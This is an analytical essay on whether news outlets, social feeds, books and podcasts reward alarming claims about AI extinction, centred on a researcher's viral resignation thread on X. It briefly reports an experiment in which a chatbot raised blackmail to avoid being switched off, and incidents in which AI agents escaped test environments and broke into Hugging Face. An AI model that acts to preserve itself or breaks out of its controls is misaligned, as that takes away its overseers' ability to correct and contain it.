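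Much of the increase came from specific misuses, such as email fraud and cheating in exams. Vague threats from AI in general also roughly doubled, from 13% to 28% of the sentences by one reader's count and from 16% to 30.5% by the other's. But mentions of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do a wide range of tasks as well as people can, stayed at about 1.9% of articles. This suggests that the news became more negative but not more extreme. The measure is imperfect because reporters can write about extinction without mentioning artificial general intelligence, and some of the vague threats may have been existential.

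Headlines changed in the same direction. *An Alien in the Newsroom* (2024), by researchers at the University of Málaga, compares 1,682 headlines about AI from ten European and American newspapers over the same 12 months. Negative sentiment rose by 59% after the launch, and positive sentiment fell by 26%. The researchers also built an index of "AI anxiety", meant to capture headlines that present AI as an alien force beyond human control. They looked for features such as AI performing human actions, words about the future or uncertainty, and clickbait techniques. The index rose by 61% in regional papers such as the *Manchester Evening News* but fell by 7% in national ones such as the *Guardian* and *Le Monde*. The index doesn't count predictions of extinction, and a headline like "What will ChatGPT do next?" has several of the features they looked for.

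### Who gets quoted

Selection depends on whose views reach the public, which topic counts don't show. According to Nielsen, Brennen's 2018 study found that a third of the different sources British reporters used came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. A later study by Brennen and others covered 30 years of British and American news. Ryazanov and colleagues summarise it as finding that the ten most cited AI scholars took up 70% of the media space in both countries. When attention is that concentrated, replacing two or three regular guests could noticeably change the range of opinion people hear.

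Vicsek and colleagues found that an article's tone varied with its sources. Of their 208 articles, 155 quoted a current company employee, 32 quoted a former employee, and eight quoted an activist. Of the articles in which everyone quoted had a stake in the AI product under discussion, 71% mainly described benefits, compared with 12% of those that quoted nobody with a stake or nobody at all. Drawbacks were the main focus of 56% of the articles that quoted former employees and seven of the eight that quoted activists. This doesn't show that sources determine the tone, since a journalist who has already decided to write a critical article will look for critics.

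The press's reliance on industry sources, often cited as evidence that it is too kind to AI and therefore not preoccupied with doom, is weaker evidence now that executives of AI companies also talk about catastrophe. The inference was reasonable in 2018, when companies mostly talked about their products. Ryazanov and colleagues found that words for leaders, such as "CEO" or "president", rose from 0.6% to 1.1% of all frames after ChatGPT. An article that quotes only a chief executive may promote AI, warn about it or, if Andrew Ng is right about companies' motives, do both. Newer studies of sourcing would have to record what industry sources say as well as where they work.

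### Weiss-Blatt's criticism of the press

Nirit Weiss-Blatt calls the trend in coverage an "AI panic". Nielsen summarises her work as documenting a tendency among some journalists to follow the newsroom rule that "if it bleeds, it leads". On this account, they emphasise possible extinction and so draw attention away from present problems, such as discrimination, inequality and AI's use of energy and water.

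The counts partly support her. In the data of Allaham and colleagues, discrimination and bias appeared in 13% of articles on harms and privacy in 13.6%, each nearly twice the share for existential risks. The environment, though, got about a quarter as many articles as existential risk. Even this gap doesn't show that one subject displaced the other. Testing that would require checking whether environmental stories became rarer in the months when extinction stories became more common, and the published figures are averages over almost three years. Allaham and colleagues conclude that news media care more about harms people can already see than about public figures' statements on superintelligence, and they found the neglect of the environment perplexing.

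An average across 157 news sites could also hide a few prestigious newspapers that promote doomsday voices while the other sites report on chatbots and share prices. Those few might matter most, because politicians and other journalists read them. The best evidence on such newspapers is limited. Vicsek and colleagues found almost no talk of extinction in three of them, but the articles they studied date from before the subject became popular. The anxiety index in national newspapers fell after ChatGPT's release, but it measures anxiety, not coverage of extinction.

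The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* summarises a study of AI reporting in the *New York Times*, the Dutch *De Volkskrant* and the Brazilian *Folha de S.Paulo* from June 2020 to September 2023. João Magalhães of Manchester and Rik Smit of the University of Groningen found that comparisons between AI and nuclear weapons or climate change were common in all three papers. Weiss-Blatt could fairly cite this as a sign that existential fears had entered the prestige press. But the summary gives no counts, so it doesn't show what share of articles made such comparisons.

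Magalhães's own complaint about the newspapers is almost the opposite of hers. He says they presented AI as inevitable, which served the interests of large technology companies, and should have given more space to people who call for radical resistance to it. Both critics think journalists left out important views, but they disagree about which ones.

It is also hard to say how much coverage of extinction would be too much. A figure of 7% of articles on harms looks high next to the 3% of researchers who, according to Portfolio, named existential risk as their main concern, but low next to the half of AI Impacts' latest respondents who put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more. Neither comparison is a proper test, because newspapers don't allocate space in proportion to expert worry on any other subject either. Plane crashes get far more coverage than their share of deaths,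 and few people take this as proof that aviation reporters are alarmist.

### Why a share of coverage does not measure reward

All of these studies measure how common a topic is. The charge against the media concerns what a journalist or speaker gains by choosing an extreme claim over a moderate one. That gain can't be inferred from how often a topic appears, since even a rare topic can be highly rewarding.

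The share of articles that mention extinction doesn't show how much people read about it, because some articles get more readers than others. Suppose that 7.24% of articles on the harms of AI mention extinction. If each got five times as many readers as the average article on other harms, they would account for 28% of all reading about the harms of AI. With 13 times as many readers, they would account for half, and with half as many, under 4%. These multipliers are invented for illustration.

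Placement has a similar effect. An article at the top of a home page will get more readers than one far below it, and a phrase in the headline will reach people who never open the article. Most of these counts don't account for placement. Vicsek and colleagues found that grand claims about what AI would achieve tended to take up one or two sentences within an article, usually attributed to someone from the industry with a stake in the product. The 7.24% figure overstates the prominence of extinction claims if they are confined to a sentence or two in the same way, and understates it if they are in the headlines.

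Getting published is also a reward, but the studies can't measure it because they include only what was published, not what editors turned down. With 7% of published pieces about extinction, editors would be strongly favouring the subject if it made up 1% of the articles and interviews offered to newspapers, but holding it back if it made up 20%.

Topic counts also group moderate and extreme claims about extinction together. An article reporting that the median researcher gives a 10% chance of catastrophe goes into the same category as a guest column claiming that everyone will certainly die. Even an accurate count of articles on existential risk can't show which kind of claim gets more attention. A more direct method would be to follow named people with known views and compare how often journalists quote them, as researchers have done with climate contrarians.

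Paywalls may also hide some of the reward for extreme claims. A newspaper that expects a frightening essay to sell subscriptions has a good reason to charge for it, and Allaham and colleagues probably couldn't download paywalled essays. But free sites, which depend on advertising and need as many clicks as possible, could equally have the stronger motive to frighten people. Data on subscriptions and page views would help to show which motive is stronger, but publishers, not academics, hold most of it.

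Finally, a topic's share of AI coverage can stay the same while the number of articles mentioning it grows. Articles mentioning artificial general intelligence made up about 1.9% of Ryazanov and colleagues' sample both before and after ChatGPT, but their number rose from 15 to 100. Someone who read the news in general would have met the idea almost seven times as often, and might reasonably have felt that the media had become obsessed with it.

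The most recent articles in any of these samples date from October 2024, before the debate intensified in September 2026 around the time of Coxon's resignation, so 7.24% is not a current figure. Extinction may now make up a much larger share of AI coverage, or coverage of it may have grown in step with AI coverage as a whole. Repeating the count with the same search terms and categories would show which, but it would not show whether the most extreme speakers gained the most from the coverage.

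## Whether alarming headlines and posts travel further

Randomised headline tests can show whether a writer gains by choosing the more frightening of two headlines, because different readers see the same story under different headlines. In these tests, one negative word has only a small effect on clicks, but a social media feed can turn a small advantage into a very large difference in reach.

### How a feed spreads a post

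X, the social network formerly called Twitter, uses engagement ranking, which means that software orders each person's feed by how they are likely to react. In 2023 the company published much of the code behind its feed, along with an explanation by its engineers. Whenever someone opened the app, the software took roughly these steps:

1. It collected about 1,500 recent posts, half from accounts the person followed and half from strangers.
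2. For each post, it predicted the probability that this person would like it, repost it, reply to it, and so on.
3. It multiplied each probability by a weight and added up the results to get a score.
4. It put the posts with the highest scores at the top, after removing blocked accounts and making sure that no single author filled the feed.

In April 2023 a like had a weight of 0.5, a repost 1 and a reply 13.5. Blocking the author or asking to see less of them had a weight of −74. Leaving out some other reactions, the score was:

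score = 0.5 × P(like) + 1 × P(repost) + 13.5 × P(reply) − 74 × P(block or "show less")

Suppose X's 2023 ranking software expects 4% of people to like a careful post about AI, 0.5% to repost it and 0.2% to reply. The post scores 0.052. An alarming post with 3% likes, the same reposts and 1% replies scores 0.155, about three times as much, and hostile replies count as much as replies that agree. But if the software also expects 0.1% of people to block the author, the alarming post's score falls to 0.081, which removes most of its advantage. These probabilities are invented, and X has rebuilt much of the system since 2023, so today's weights may be different.

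Reach also compounds, because people who repost something show it to their own followers, some of whom repost it in turn. Suppose 10,000 people see a post, and every 100 viewers bring in another 95. After 50 rounds, the post has about 185,000 views. A second post that starts with the same audience, but gains 105 viewers for every 100, has about 2.2 million. The second post is only about a tenth better at attracting viewers, but it ends up with about twelve times as many views. A ratio of view counts can therefore greatly exaggerate how much more appealing one post was.

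YouTube's recommendations depend on what each person is likely to click, how long they will watch and how satisfied they will be afterwards. A frightening title makes a click more likely, but it helps the video much less if viewers feel cheated and leave after ten seconds.

X and YouTube both pay creators for some of this attention. In 2023, X began sharing revenue from advertisements in the replies to creators' posts, and in November 2024 it switched to paying according to how much its paying subscribers engage with the posts. YouTube gives creators 55% of the advertising revenue from ordinary videos. Creators need enough subscribers or views to qualify, so a newcomer's first post usually earns nothing. Neither company pays extra for alarm itself, so an alarming post earns more only if it attracts more viewers. Alarm can also reduce earnings, because YouTube restricts advertising on some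 videos about violence.

### Tests of headlines and feeds

The largest headline experiment comes from Upworthy, an American website known for uplifting stories. Between 2013 and 2015, the site randomly showed visitors different headlines for the same story to see which got the most clicks. In *Negativity Drives Online News Consumption* (2023), Claire Robertson and colleagues analysed 22,743 of these tests, covering about 105,000 versions of stories, 370 million displays and 5.7 million clicks. In a headline of average length, each additional negative word raised the click rate by 2.3%, while positive words lowered it.

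The 2.3% is a relative increase. Upworthy's visitors clicked on about 1.5% of the headlines they saw, so 100,000 displays would bring about 1,540 clicks without the extra negative word and about 1,575 with it. Visitors were shown headlines at random, so the words themselves probably made the difference. But the study measured negative words, not extreme claims, and when Robertson and colleagues sorted the words by emotion, sad words raised the click rate while fearful words slightly lowered it. The study therefore only weakly supports the idea that frightening readers about AI is an easy way to get clicks. Upworthy's readers a decade ago may also have been unusual, since they had come to the site for heart-warming stories.

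The best-known study of sharing is *Emotion Shapes the Diffusion of Moralized Content in Social Networks* (2017) by William Brady and colleagues. They collected 563,312 tweets about gun control, same-sex marriage and climate change, and counted words that are both moral and emotional, such as "hate". Each additional such word was associated with about 20% more retweets. But the words weren't assigned at random, and people may use angrier language about events that others would have shared anyway.

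Jason Burton, Nicole Cruz and Ulrike Hahn (2021) showed how serious this problem could be in *Reconsidering Evidence of Moral Contagion in Online Social Networks*. They tested the theory on other collections of tweets and compared it with a deliberately absurd alternative, "XYZ contagion", in which the number of Xs, Ys and Zs in a tweet determines how far it spreads. Moral-emotional words predicted retweets no better than those letters did. Brady and Jay Van Bavel responded with a preregistered replication and a meta-analysis of 27 studies, covering about 4.8 million posts. Each moral-emotional word was associated with an average increase in sharing of about 13%.

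The reply makes it unlikely that the original result was a fluke, but it doesn't refute the objection, because the same confounding factor could produce the association in most of the 27 datasets. Until someone randomises the words in otherwise identical posts, the 13% figure is best treated as a prediction about which posts will spread, not as an estimate of how much further a post would spread if its author added "hate".

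In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2025), Smitha Milli and colleagues asked 806 Twitter users in February 2023 to rate posts from the top of their normal, engagement-based feed and posts from a chronological feed. Among political posts, 62% of those in the engagement feed expressed anger, compared with 52% in the chronological feed, and 46% expressed hostility to the other political side, compared with 38%. Users slightly preferred the engagement feed's posts overall, but not its political posts. When Milli and colleagues ranked posts by what users said they wanted, anger and hostility fell, though users might then have seen less from people they disagree with.

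These results fit some warnings about AI better than others. A post accusing named companies of risking everyone's lives for profit blames someone for a moral wrong, like much of the political material that Milli and colleagues studied. A post saying that an unprecedented technology may escape human control is frightening but accuses nobody. If feeds mostly amplify anger, the accusation should spread further than the forecast, even if the forecast is more extreme.

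### From "blackmail" to "murder"

One AI example comes close to a headline test. Drew Spartz makes videos about AI safety for his YouTube channel Species, which has more than 300,000 subscribers. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* reports what he told other video makers about one of them at an event in Berkeley, California. The video covered an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot raised the possibility of using blackmail to stay switched on, and it flopped. He then replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", based on a detail deep in Anthropic's paper, and it went on to get 10 million views.

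Both titles are negative, but the one with "murder" is more extreme. The video was about the same experiment under either title, so it should have appealed about equally to people who had already clicked. If the new title caused the video's success, viewers were responding to extremity, which the Upworthy study didn't measure.

But everyone who came across the video at a given time saw the same title. Those who saw "murder" came later, when AI may have been more prominent in the news or YouTube may have been showing the video to a different audience. The thumbnail may also have changed, since video makers often replace it when they change a title. The view counts come from Spartz himself, who was speaking at an event about how to reach the public and would probably not have mentioned a retitling that had no effect.

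YouTube lets creators show different titles to different viewers at random, which could settle the question. Suppose 10,000 people saw each title, and 500 clicked on "blackmail" while 600 clicked on "murder". Chance alone would rarely produce a gap that large. A 20% gain in clicks is small compared with the difference between a flop and a video with 10 million views, but with compounding it might be enough to cause that difference.

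A title that attracts 10 million views would earn its creator $30,000 at an invented but realistic rate of $3 per 1,000 views. Many more people see a title than click on it, and some of them may have believed that a real crime had occurred, although Anthropic's experiment was a simulation.

### Jacob Coxon's thread

On the evening of 8 September 2026, Pacific time, Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic in seven posts on X. He was 27 and had spent three years training AI models, mostly at OpenAI. He was hardly known to the public and, according to the AI newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, had never posted on X before.

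The view count rose quickly. Harding's *Anthropic Researcher Claims AI Could ‘Kill Us All,’ Publicly Quits* gives 86 million on the morning of Wednesday 9 September, and Axios' *Scoop* (2026) gives over 115 million later that day. Forlini's *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all* (2026) gives over 150 million by the following afternoon. *I Agree With Jacob* (2026), by the software blogger paddo, gives 169 million views, 790,000 likes and 164,000 reposts on Sunday 13 September. About half of the views counted by Sunday had therefore come by the first morning.

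X counts a view each time a post appears on a screen, whether or not anyone reads it, so someone who scrolls past it on a phone and later on a laptop can count twice. Fortune (2026) nevertheless wrote that the posts had reached more than 100 million people overnight. If the average person saw the post three times, 169 million views would mean about 56 million people, which is still a very large audience.

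News reports often attach the view count to the wrong sentence. The post with 169 million views is the first of the seven in the thread. In it, Coxon says that he has resigned, that neither company is acting responsibly, and that they are racing to superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". It doesn't mention extinction. The line that made the headlines, that AI developers sincerely think their technology "could kill us all by the end of the decade", comes later in the thread. Many people will have seen that line in a screenshot or a news story, but the 169 million views are for the post accusing the two companies. The studies of moral language and engagement ranking suggest that posts like that one tend to spread.

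Coxon was also less extreme than the coverage suggests. He wrote that AI could kill everyone but gave no probability. The probability reported in the press came from Evan Hubinger, who leads research at Anthropic on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend). In a reply quoted by NDTV, Hubinger said Coxon was correct and put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%. His estimate is close to the median in the latest AI Impacts survey, and is more extreme mainly because he expects the danger sooner.

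The Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon* reports that Marcus Williams, who monitors AI agents at OpenAI, put the risk at 70% without stronger regulation or a coordinated slowdown. Forlini, NDTV and Gizmodo all quoted Hubinger, whose figure was 60 percentage points lower, so they did not simply choose the most extreme figure available. Hubinger's seniority, and the fact that he worked for the company Coxon had just left, probably mattered more.

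### Why this warning spread

Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in May 2024 and posted that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) calls his post nearly identical to Coxon's and reports that it got 6.1 million views. Coxon's got about 28 times as many. Leike had jointly led OpenAI's work on controlling superhuman AI and was much better known than Coxon, so fame can't explain the difference.

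The two warnings differed. Leike complained about his employer's priorities, while Coxon accused two companies of risking everybody's life and talked about the end of the decade. Some of the gap could therefore be a reward for the stronger claim. But the posts were more than two years apart, and much else had changed.

Both men had inside knowledge that made them worth listening to. That may explain why a resignation gets more attention than an outsider's essay, but it can't explain why one insider got 28 times the views of another. Steven Adler, who had led safety work at OpenAI, announced his departure in January 2025, and Fortune (2025) quotes him calling the race to build human-level AI a "very risky gamble", almost the same metaphor Coxon used.

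Coxon's financial sacrifice may have helped the story last, but it is unlikely to have started it. He told Axios that he had left Anthropic after four months, two months before he would have received any of his shares. This counters the suspicion that AI researchers talk about danger to make their employers look powerful, though he still owns shares in OpenAI. But he gave that interview on the Wednesday, when the post already had tens of millions of views.

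Coxon himself attributes it to timing. Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun* reports that he pointed to recent cases of AI systems escaping the closed environments where companies test them. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped one and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Forlini argues that this gave the public a tangible example of AI doing something that would be a crime if a person did it. The Free Press Journal adds that Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident involving its own models the week Coxon resigned.

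Lichtenberg emphasises a different grievance, the spread of data centres. By September, 64% of respondents to a Reuters/Ipsos survey said building them rapidly was not a good thing, and 77% were worried about electricity prices. Pollsters hardly asked about data centres in 2024. People already angry with AI companies may have welcomed a reason to be angrier, whatever they thought about extinction.

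A change in mood helps explain why Coxon did better than Leike, but it is less useful for explaining the response to Mrinank Sharma, who resigned from Anthropic on 9 February 2026 with a warning that "the world is in peril". Lichtenberg reports that the warning got about 1 million views in 48 hours. Yet in the same week, the entrepreneur Matt Shumer posted an essay on X about AI taking over office work that got more than 55 million views in 24 hours, according to Kahn (2026) in *Matt Shumer’s viral blog about AI’s looming impact on knowledge workers*. The public was evidently ready for frightening news about AI that week, so Sharma may have got fewer views because of what he wrote. Tech Brew (2026) describes his letter as two pages long, with footnotes, and about several interconnected crises besides AI. It also reports that he planned to study poetry.

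paddo thinks the replies made the difference. When earlier researchers resigned, he argues, their companies mostly stayed silent, but this time senior people agreed in public. Besides Hubinger, two other Anthropic researchers, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, backed the account, and Benton called it "broadly accurate". The order of events fits. X builds the time of posting into each post's identification number, and the numbers in the links that Forlini gives put Hubinger's reply about 83 minutes after Coxon's first post. It therefore came early enough to affect most of the views.

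That isn't proof, because without hourly view counts nobody can tell whether the post was already spreading quickly when Hubinger joined in, and colleagues may have spoken up because they saw it spreading. Even if paddo is right, the reward for alarm is still part of the explanation, because Hubinger added a second alarming statement with a number in it. But the reward would then depend on corroboration, which a speaker can't produce just by choosing stronger words.

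Coxon's account had no history, but his thread reached a vast audience with help from people and outlets that already had one. paddo notes that *The Wall Street Journal* published an exclusive about Coxon 18 minutes before he posted, and that three accounts concerned with AI policy shared the thread within 15 minutes. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, adds that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who warns about AI, appeared on Joe Rogan's podcast the same day. Lambert calls this opportunistic coordination with the media, which he considers normal, and believes nobody involved expected the result. Famous people then passed the message on. TRT Haber's *Yapay zeka şirketi Anthropic araştırmacısı Coxon'un istifası yankı uyandırdı* names the investor Bill Ackman and the former presidential candidate Andrew Yang among those who responded.

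Lambert also says that fear sells, and that it is the one story people can't look away from. This may well be true, but it was just as true in 2024, so it can't explain why one warning did so much better than the last. Lambert himself attributes that difference to the changed circumstances.

Vagueness may have helped too. Forlini criticises Coxon for offering no proof or specific examples, and the journalist Taylor Lorenz accused him of "vagueposting", the practice of hinting at something so that people have to ask what it is. The Daily Dot's *Why “vagueposting” exploded on social media* (2026) quotes a theory that X promotes vague posts because users click on them to look for context in the replies. This is only a user's guess, although it fits how engagement ranking works. Coxon's first post ended by promising more thoughts below, so readers who wanted details had to open the thread.

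X had also altered its feed before the thread appeared. Birchtree's *X is a platform built for combat* quotes the head of product, Nikita Bier, as saying that a tweak would make people's posts more visible to their mutual followers. *Twitter Thoughts For You*, by the blogger Zvi, reports that accounts he follows then rose from 27% to 37% of the first 300 items in his feed, though this is only one person's feed. The tweak would have done little for a newcomer with few mutual followers, but it could have helped the well-connected researchers who shared Coxon's post. The company can also intervene much more directly. Platformer's *Yes, Elon Musk created a special system* reports that Twitter's engineers changed the code in 2023 to boost the owner's posts. There is no sign that anyone did this for Coxon, but view counts on X depend on the company's decisions as well as the public's interest.

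Finally, luck may have played a large part. Lichtenberg cites Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's theory of availability cascades, in which people find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it, whether or not it is true. He adds that an accident, such as who shares a post first, can set off a similar process. Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts (2006) tested this in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*. They offered 48 songs by unknown bands to 14,341 people. Most were divided into eight separate groups and could see how often others in their group had downloaded each song. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but most of the others could rank almost anywhere in popularity.

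The July break-in and the agreement of Coxon's colleagues are probably the strongest explanations for how far his thread spread, since both distinguish his case from Leike's and both came early enough to matter. One case cannot show how much of the remaining gap is due to his choice of words and how much to luck.

### Judging from the hits

A post about AI can go viral without being about extinction. Shumer's essay was about jobs, and Nahman later put its views at 80 million in *The "world" according to AI pushers*. Posts on X can also go viral without being about anything important. The Daily Dot traces the fashion for vagueposting to a December 2025 joke about an unexplained danger in a new water bottle design.

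| Post on X | Subject | Views | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coxon, September 2026 | recklessness of AI companies | 169 million after five days | paddo |
| Shumer, February 2026 | AI and office jobs | 55 million in a day, later 80 million | Kahn; Nahman |
| Water bottle joke, December 2025 | a hint at a secret danger | 32.6 million | The Daily Dot |
| Leike, May 2024 | neglect of safety at OpenAI | 6.1 million | Lichtenberg |
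| Sharma, February 2026 | a world in peril | about 1 million after two days | Lichtenberg |

Some of these counts are uncertain. *The Poet Who Saw Mythos First*, a blog post about Sharma, says fifteen million people saw his thread. That figure and the lower count could both be roughly right if the thread kept spreading after the first two days, but Coxon's lead over Sharma would then be about elevenfold instead of 169-fold.

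The joke got more than five times as many views as Leike's warning. It got about five likes per 1,000 views, roughly the same as Coxon's post. Sharma's resignation had about 5,000 reposts after two days, or five per 1,000 views on Lichtenberg's figures, while Coxon's post had one per 1,000. A post usually reaches sympathetic people first, and the share who repost it tends to fall as it spreads to people who don't care, so the higher rate doesn't necessarily mean Sharma was more persuasive.

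The table leaves out nearly every post about AI, because hardly anyone reports the view count of a post that few people saw. Suppose that people publish 10,000 alarming posts about AI in a month and 1,000 moderate ones, and that one post in 1,000 goes viral whatever its tone. About ten alarming posts and one moderate post will go viral. A journalist who looks only at those eleven may conclude that alarm helps posts spread, although it made no difference. The journalist would need to count the posts that didn't go viral as well to find out whether tone mattered.

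Alarming messages that fail to spread are easy to find. Tech Brew counted at least four prominent people who very publicly left AI companies in a single week of February 2026, though not all of them left over fears of catastrophe. Only a few such departures are still remembered. Messages backed by an organisation can also fail to find an audience. The videos on the nonprofit ControlAI's own YouTube channel drew little more than 8,000 views in total in 2025 and 2026.

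Averages are also misleading when one case is much larger than the rest. By the table's figures, the resignations of Coxon, Leike and Sharma averaged about 59 million views, but the median was 6.1 million. A researcher who resigns with a warning should expect an audience much closer to the median, or well below it, because these three are among the resignations that the press noticed. The small chance of a huge audience may still tempt people.

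A fair test would choose the authors before anyone knew which of their posts would succeed. Researchers could collect a year of posts from a few hundred people who work on AI, have readers rate how extreme each post is without seeing its view count, and compare each author's extreme posts with their moderate ones from the same weeks. This would remove the effect of fame and much of the effect of the news, though people may save their strongest language for their most important announcements. Randomly showing viewers different titles for the same YouTube video would address that problem too, and a creator who already makes videos about AI could run this test on their next video.

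## What books, podcasts, films and sponsored videos show

Anyone can post on X, but a book, podcast interview or film needs the approval of agents, editors, producers or hosts, who have to guess what will sell. Few of the works they choose become hits. Jane Friedman, who reports on the book trade, quotes an analysis by Kristen McLean of BookScan, which tracks American print sales. Of 45,571 new titles from ten large publishers, 163 sold at least 100,000 copies within a year.

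When a few hits pay for a publisher's other books, a risky book can be a better investment than a safe one. Suppose a publisher is sure that a survey of expert opinion on AI will sell 5,000 copies, while a book predicting extinction has a 95% chance of selling 2,000 and a 5% chance of selling 100,000. The extinction book will probably sell less, but it would sell 6,900 copies on average, so a publisher with a long list should prefer it even if the editor doesn't believe the prediction.

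### Why one thesis is easier to sell

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit that campaigns to halt the development of superhuman AI. The title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, states its whole argument. Penguin's description of the book on its British website calls superintelligent AI a "global suicide bomb" and says that the technology may be complex but the facts are simple. A podcast producer can turn the title into an opening question without reading the book. A statement such as "Researchers' estimates range from under 1% to over 25%, depending on the wording" describes the state of opinion more accurately, but it gives a guest no clear position to defend.

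A stark thesis also makes people suspect that its author is a crank. A commenter on *New endorsements for If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a post on the forum LessWrong, says the title makes readers want to find out whether the book is nonsense, and that praise from well-known people is one of the quickest ways to settle the question. Another replies that the same praise would have had less effect if the title were timid. If they are right, extreme claims most help authors who can get respectable endorsements, and an unknown author with the same title might only be ignored.

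People who worry about AI disagree over which kind of message works. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* describes one camp that thinks caution keeps academics, companies and governments willing to listen, while MIRI thinks the public is tired of carefully tested phrases and might respond to plain speech. Each camp sincerely holds the view it wants to publicise and also believes that view makes better publicity, so a blunt title is poor evidence of exaggeration.

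Literary agents don't always recognise that a book with a strong thesis could sell. The journalist Gil Duran wrote *The Nerd Reich*, which accuses Silicon Valley billionaires of fascism and a war on democracy. Duran (2026) recalls in *The Nerd Reich is a New York Times Instant Bestseller* that only one agent took him seriously when no other would answer his queries. The book then entered the *New York Times* hardcover nonfiction list in third place.

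### Books on the bestseller lists

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* came out on 16 September 2025. Another LessWrong post, *IABIED is on the NYT bestseller list*, reports that the book reached eighth place on the New York Times hardcover nonfiction list and seventh on the combined print and e-book list. The book's Wikipedia article dates the listing to 5 October.

A different list suggests more modest sales. Publishers Weekly (2025) ranked hardcover nonfiction by BookScan's count for the week ending 20 September, and Yudkowsky and Soares's book was not in the top ten. *History Matters*, a collection by the historian David McCullough, was ninth. Publishers Weekly's *Hardcover Frontlist Nonfiction* (2025) reports that McCullough's book sold 5,988 copies the following week, bringing its total to 15,205. It had therefore sold about 9,200 copies by 20 September, so Yudkowsky and Soares's book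 must have sold fewer than that in the week ending that day. A week later their book was outside the top 25, and the 25th book on the list sold 3,694 copies.

These figures put the book's American hardcover sales for its first two weeks below about 13,000. A book can rank eighth on the *New York Times* list and miss the *Publishers Weekly* top ten because five of the ten *Publishers Weekly* titles were cookbooks or self-help, which the *Times* mostly ranks separately. BookScan leaves out e-books and audiobooks, which may matter for a book about technology, and these numbers don't cover the British edition or sales after September.

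At common royalty rates on a $30 book, 13,000 hardcovers would earn the two authors only about $47,000 between them. The larger reward was probably attention. On publication day, MIRI's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies release day* (2025) listed a *New York Times* profile of Yudkowsky, interviews with the *Times* podcast *Hard Fork* and with Semafor, an appearance by Soares on Steve Bannon's *War Room* and an excerpt in *The Atlantic*. Many people will have come across the thesis in one of these places without buying the book.

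For comparison, here are some other recent books about AI or the people who build it, with the best public evidence of how they sold.

| Book | Position | Evidence of sales |
|---|---|---|
| *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025) | alarm | 8th on the *New York Times* hardcover list |
| *Obsolete* (2026) | alarm, with a plan for avoiding the worst | first among new releases in two narrow online categories |
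| *The Nerd Reich* (August 2026) | political attack on technology billionaires | 3rd on the *New York Times* hardcover list |
| *Superagency* (January 2025) | optimism | advertised as a *New York Times* bestseller |
| *Co-Intelligence* (April 2024) | moderate, practical | advertised as a *New York Times* bestseller |
| *The AI Con* (May 2025) | scepticism | no public sales total |
| *AI Snake Oil* (September 2024) | scepticism | no public sales total |

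*Superagency*, by Reid Hoffman and Greg Beato, argues that AI will give people more control over their lives. *Co-Intelligence*, by the business professor Ethan Mollick, is mostly about how to work with AI. Both are billed as bestsellers, so a book about AI doesn't need to predict a catastrophe to reach the list. *The Nerd Reich* did better than Yudkowsky and Soares's book, with a thesis that is just as stark but has nothing to do with extinction. These books say such different things about AI that having one idea that fits on the cover may matter more than what the book predicts.

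Among the sceptical books, Emily Bender and Alex Hanna's *The AI Con* treats both the promises and the doomsday warnings as hype, while Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's *AI Snake Oil* concentrates on products that don't work. *AI Snake Oil* came from Princeton University Press, which can't market a book the way a large commercial publisher can. If it sold a tenth as many copies as *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, part of the gap would be due to the publisher.

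Differences in fame distort the comparison further. Kamala Harris's book sold 170,124 copies in its first week, at least 18 times as many as Yudkowsky and Soares sold in theirs, because readers already knew who she was. Hoffman co-founded LinkedIn, and Mollick has a popular newsletter. A good measure of the reward for a position on AI would compare two books by equally famous authors from the same publisher in the same season, but no such pair exists.

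Supporters can also push a book up the bestseller lists. On the Effective Altruism Forum, whose members try to do as much good as possible with their money and careers, *Consider Preordering If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* asked readers to order early to help the book's chances and gave advice about bulk orders. Preorders count towards first-week sales, so a few thousand supporters can lift a book that would otherwise have sold slowly. Asking for preorders is common and there is nothing improper in it, but sales to people who already agree with the thesis don't show whether it attracts anyone else. The sharp drop in the second week would fit a burst of preorders, although such drops are common for new books.

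Authors' claims about their own sales need similar care. Garrison Lovely's newsletter Obsolete announced in autumn 2026 that his book of the same name had apparently cleared out retailers' stock, and that it was the top new release in technology on Kindle and in computer science on Audible. A book can sell out because few copies were printed, and a narrow category has few competitors. Lovely is giving his share of the royalties to Irreplaceable, a campaign whose board he sits on, so he won't keep that money, though he may still gain influence.

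### Comparing episodes of one podcast

Podcasts allow a fairer comparison than books because episodes of one show share a host, a format and much of their audience. The entrepreneur Steven Bartlett interviews athletes, doctors and psychologists on *The Diary of a CEO*, and has also interviewed the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell and Roman Yampolskiy about the dangers of AI. In March 2023, Lex Fridman published interviews with Yudkowsky and with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, within a week of each other. Dwarkesh Patel has interviewed at length both Daniel Kokotajlo, who expects superhuman AI soon and fears the result, and Andrej Karpathy, who thinks AI that can do what people do is a decade away.

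Comparing raw views would still be misleading, because Altman was far more famous than Yudkowsky and older episodes have had more time to collect views. A better measure divides each episode's views after, say, 30 days by the median for that show's episodes in the same half-year. An interview with 3 million views on a show that usually gets 1.5 million scores 2, as does one with 200,000 views on a show that usually gets 100,000. If alarmed AI guests had a median score of 1.4 and other AI guests of similar fame had 1.1, alarm would bring about 27% more views relative to what each show usually gets. These numbers are invented, but YouTube displays view counts, so someone could collect real ones starting with the next episode.

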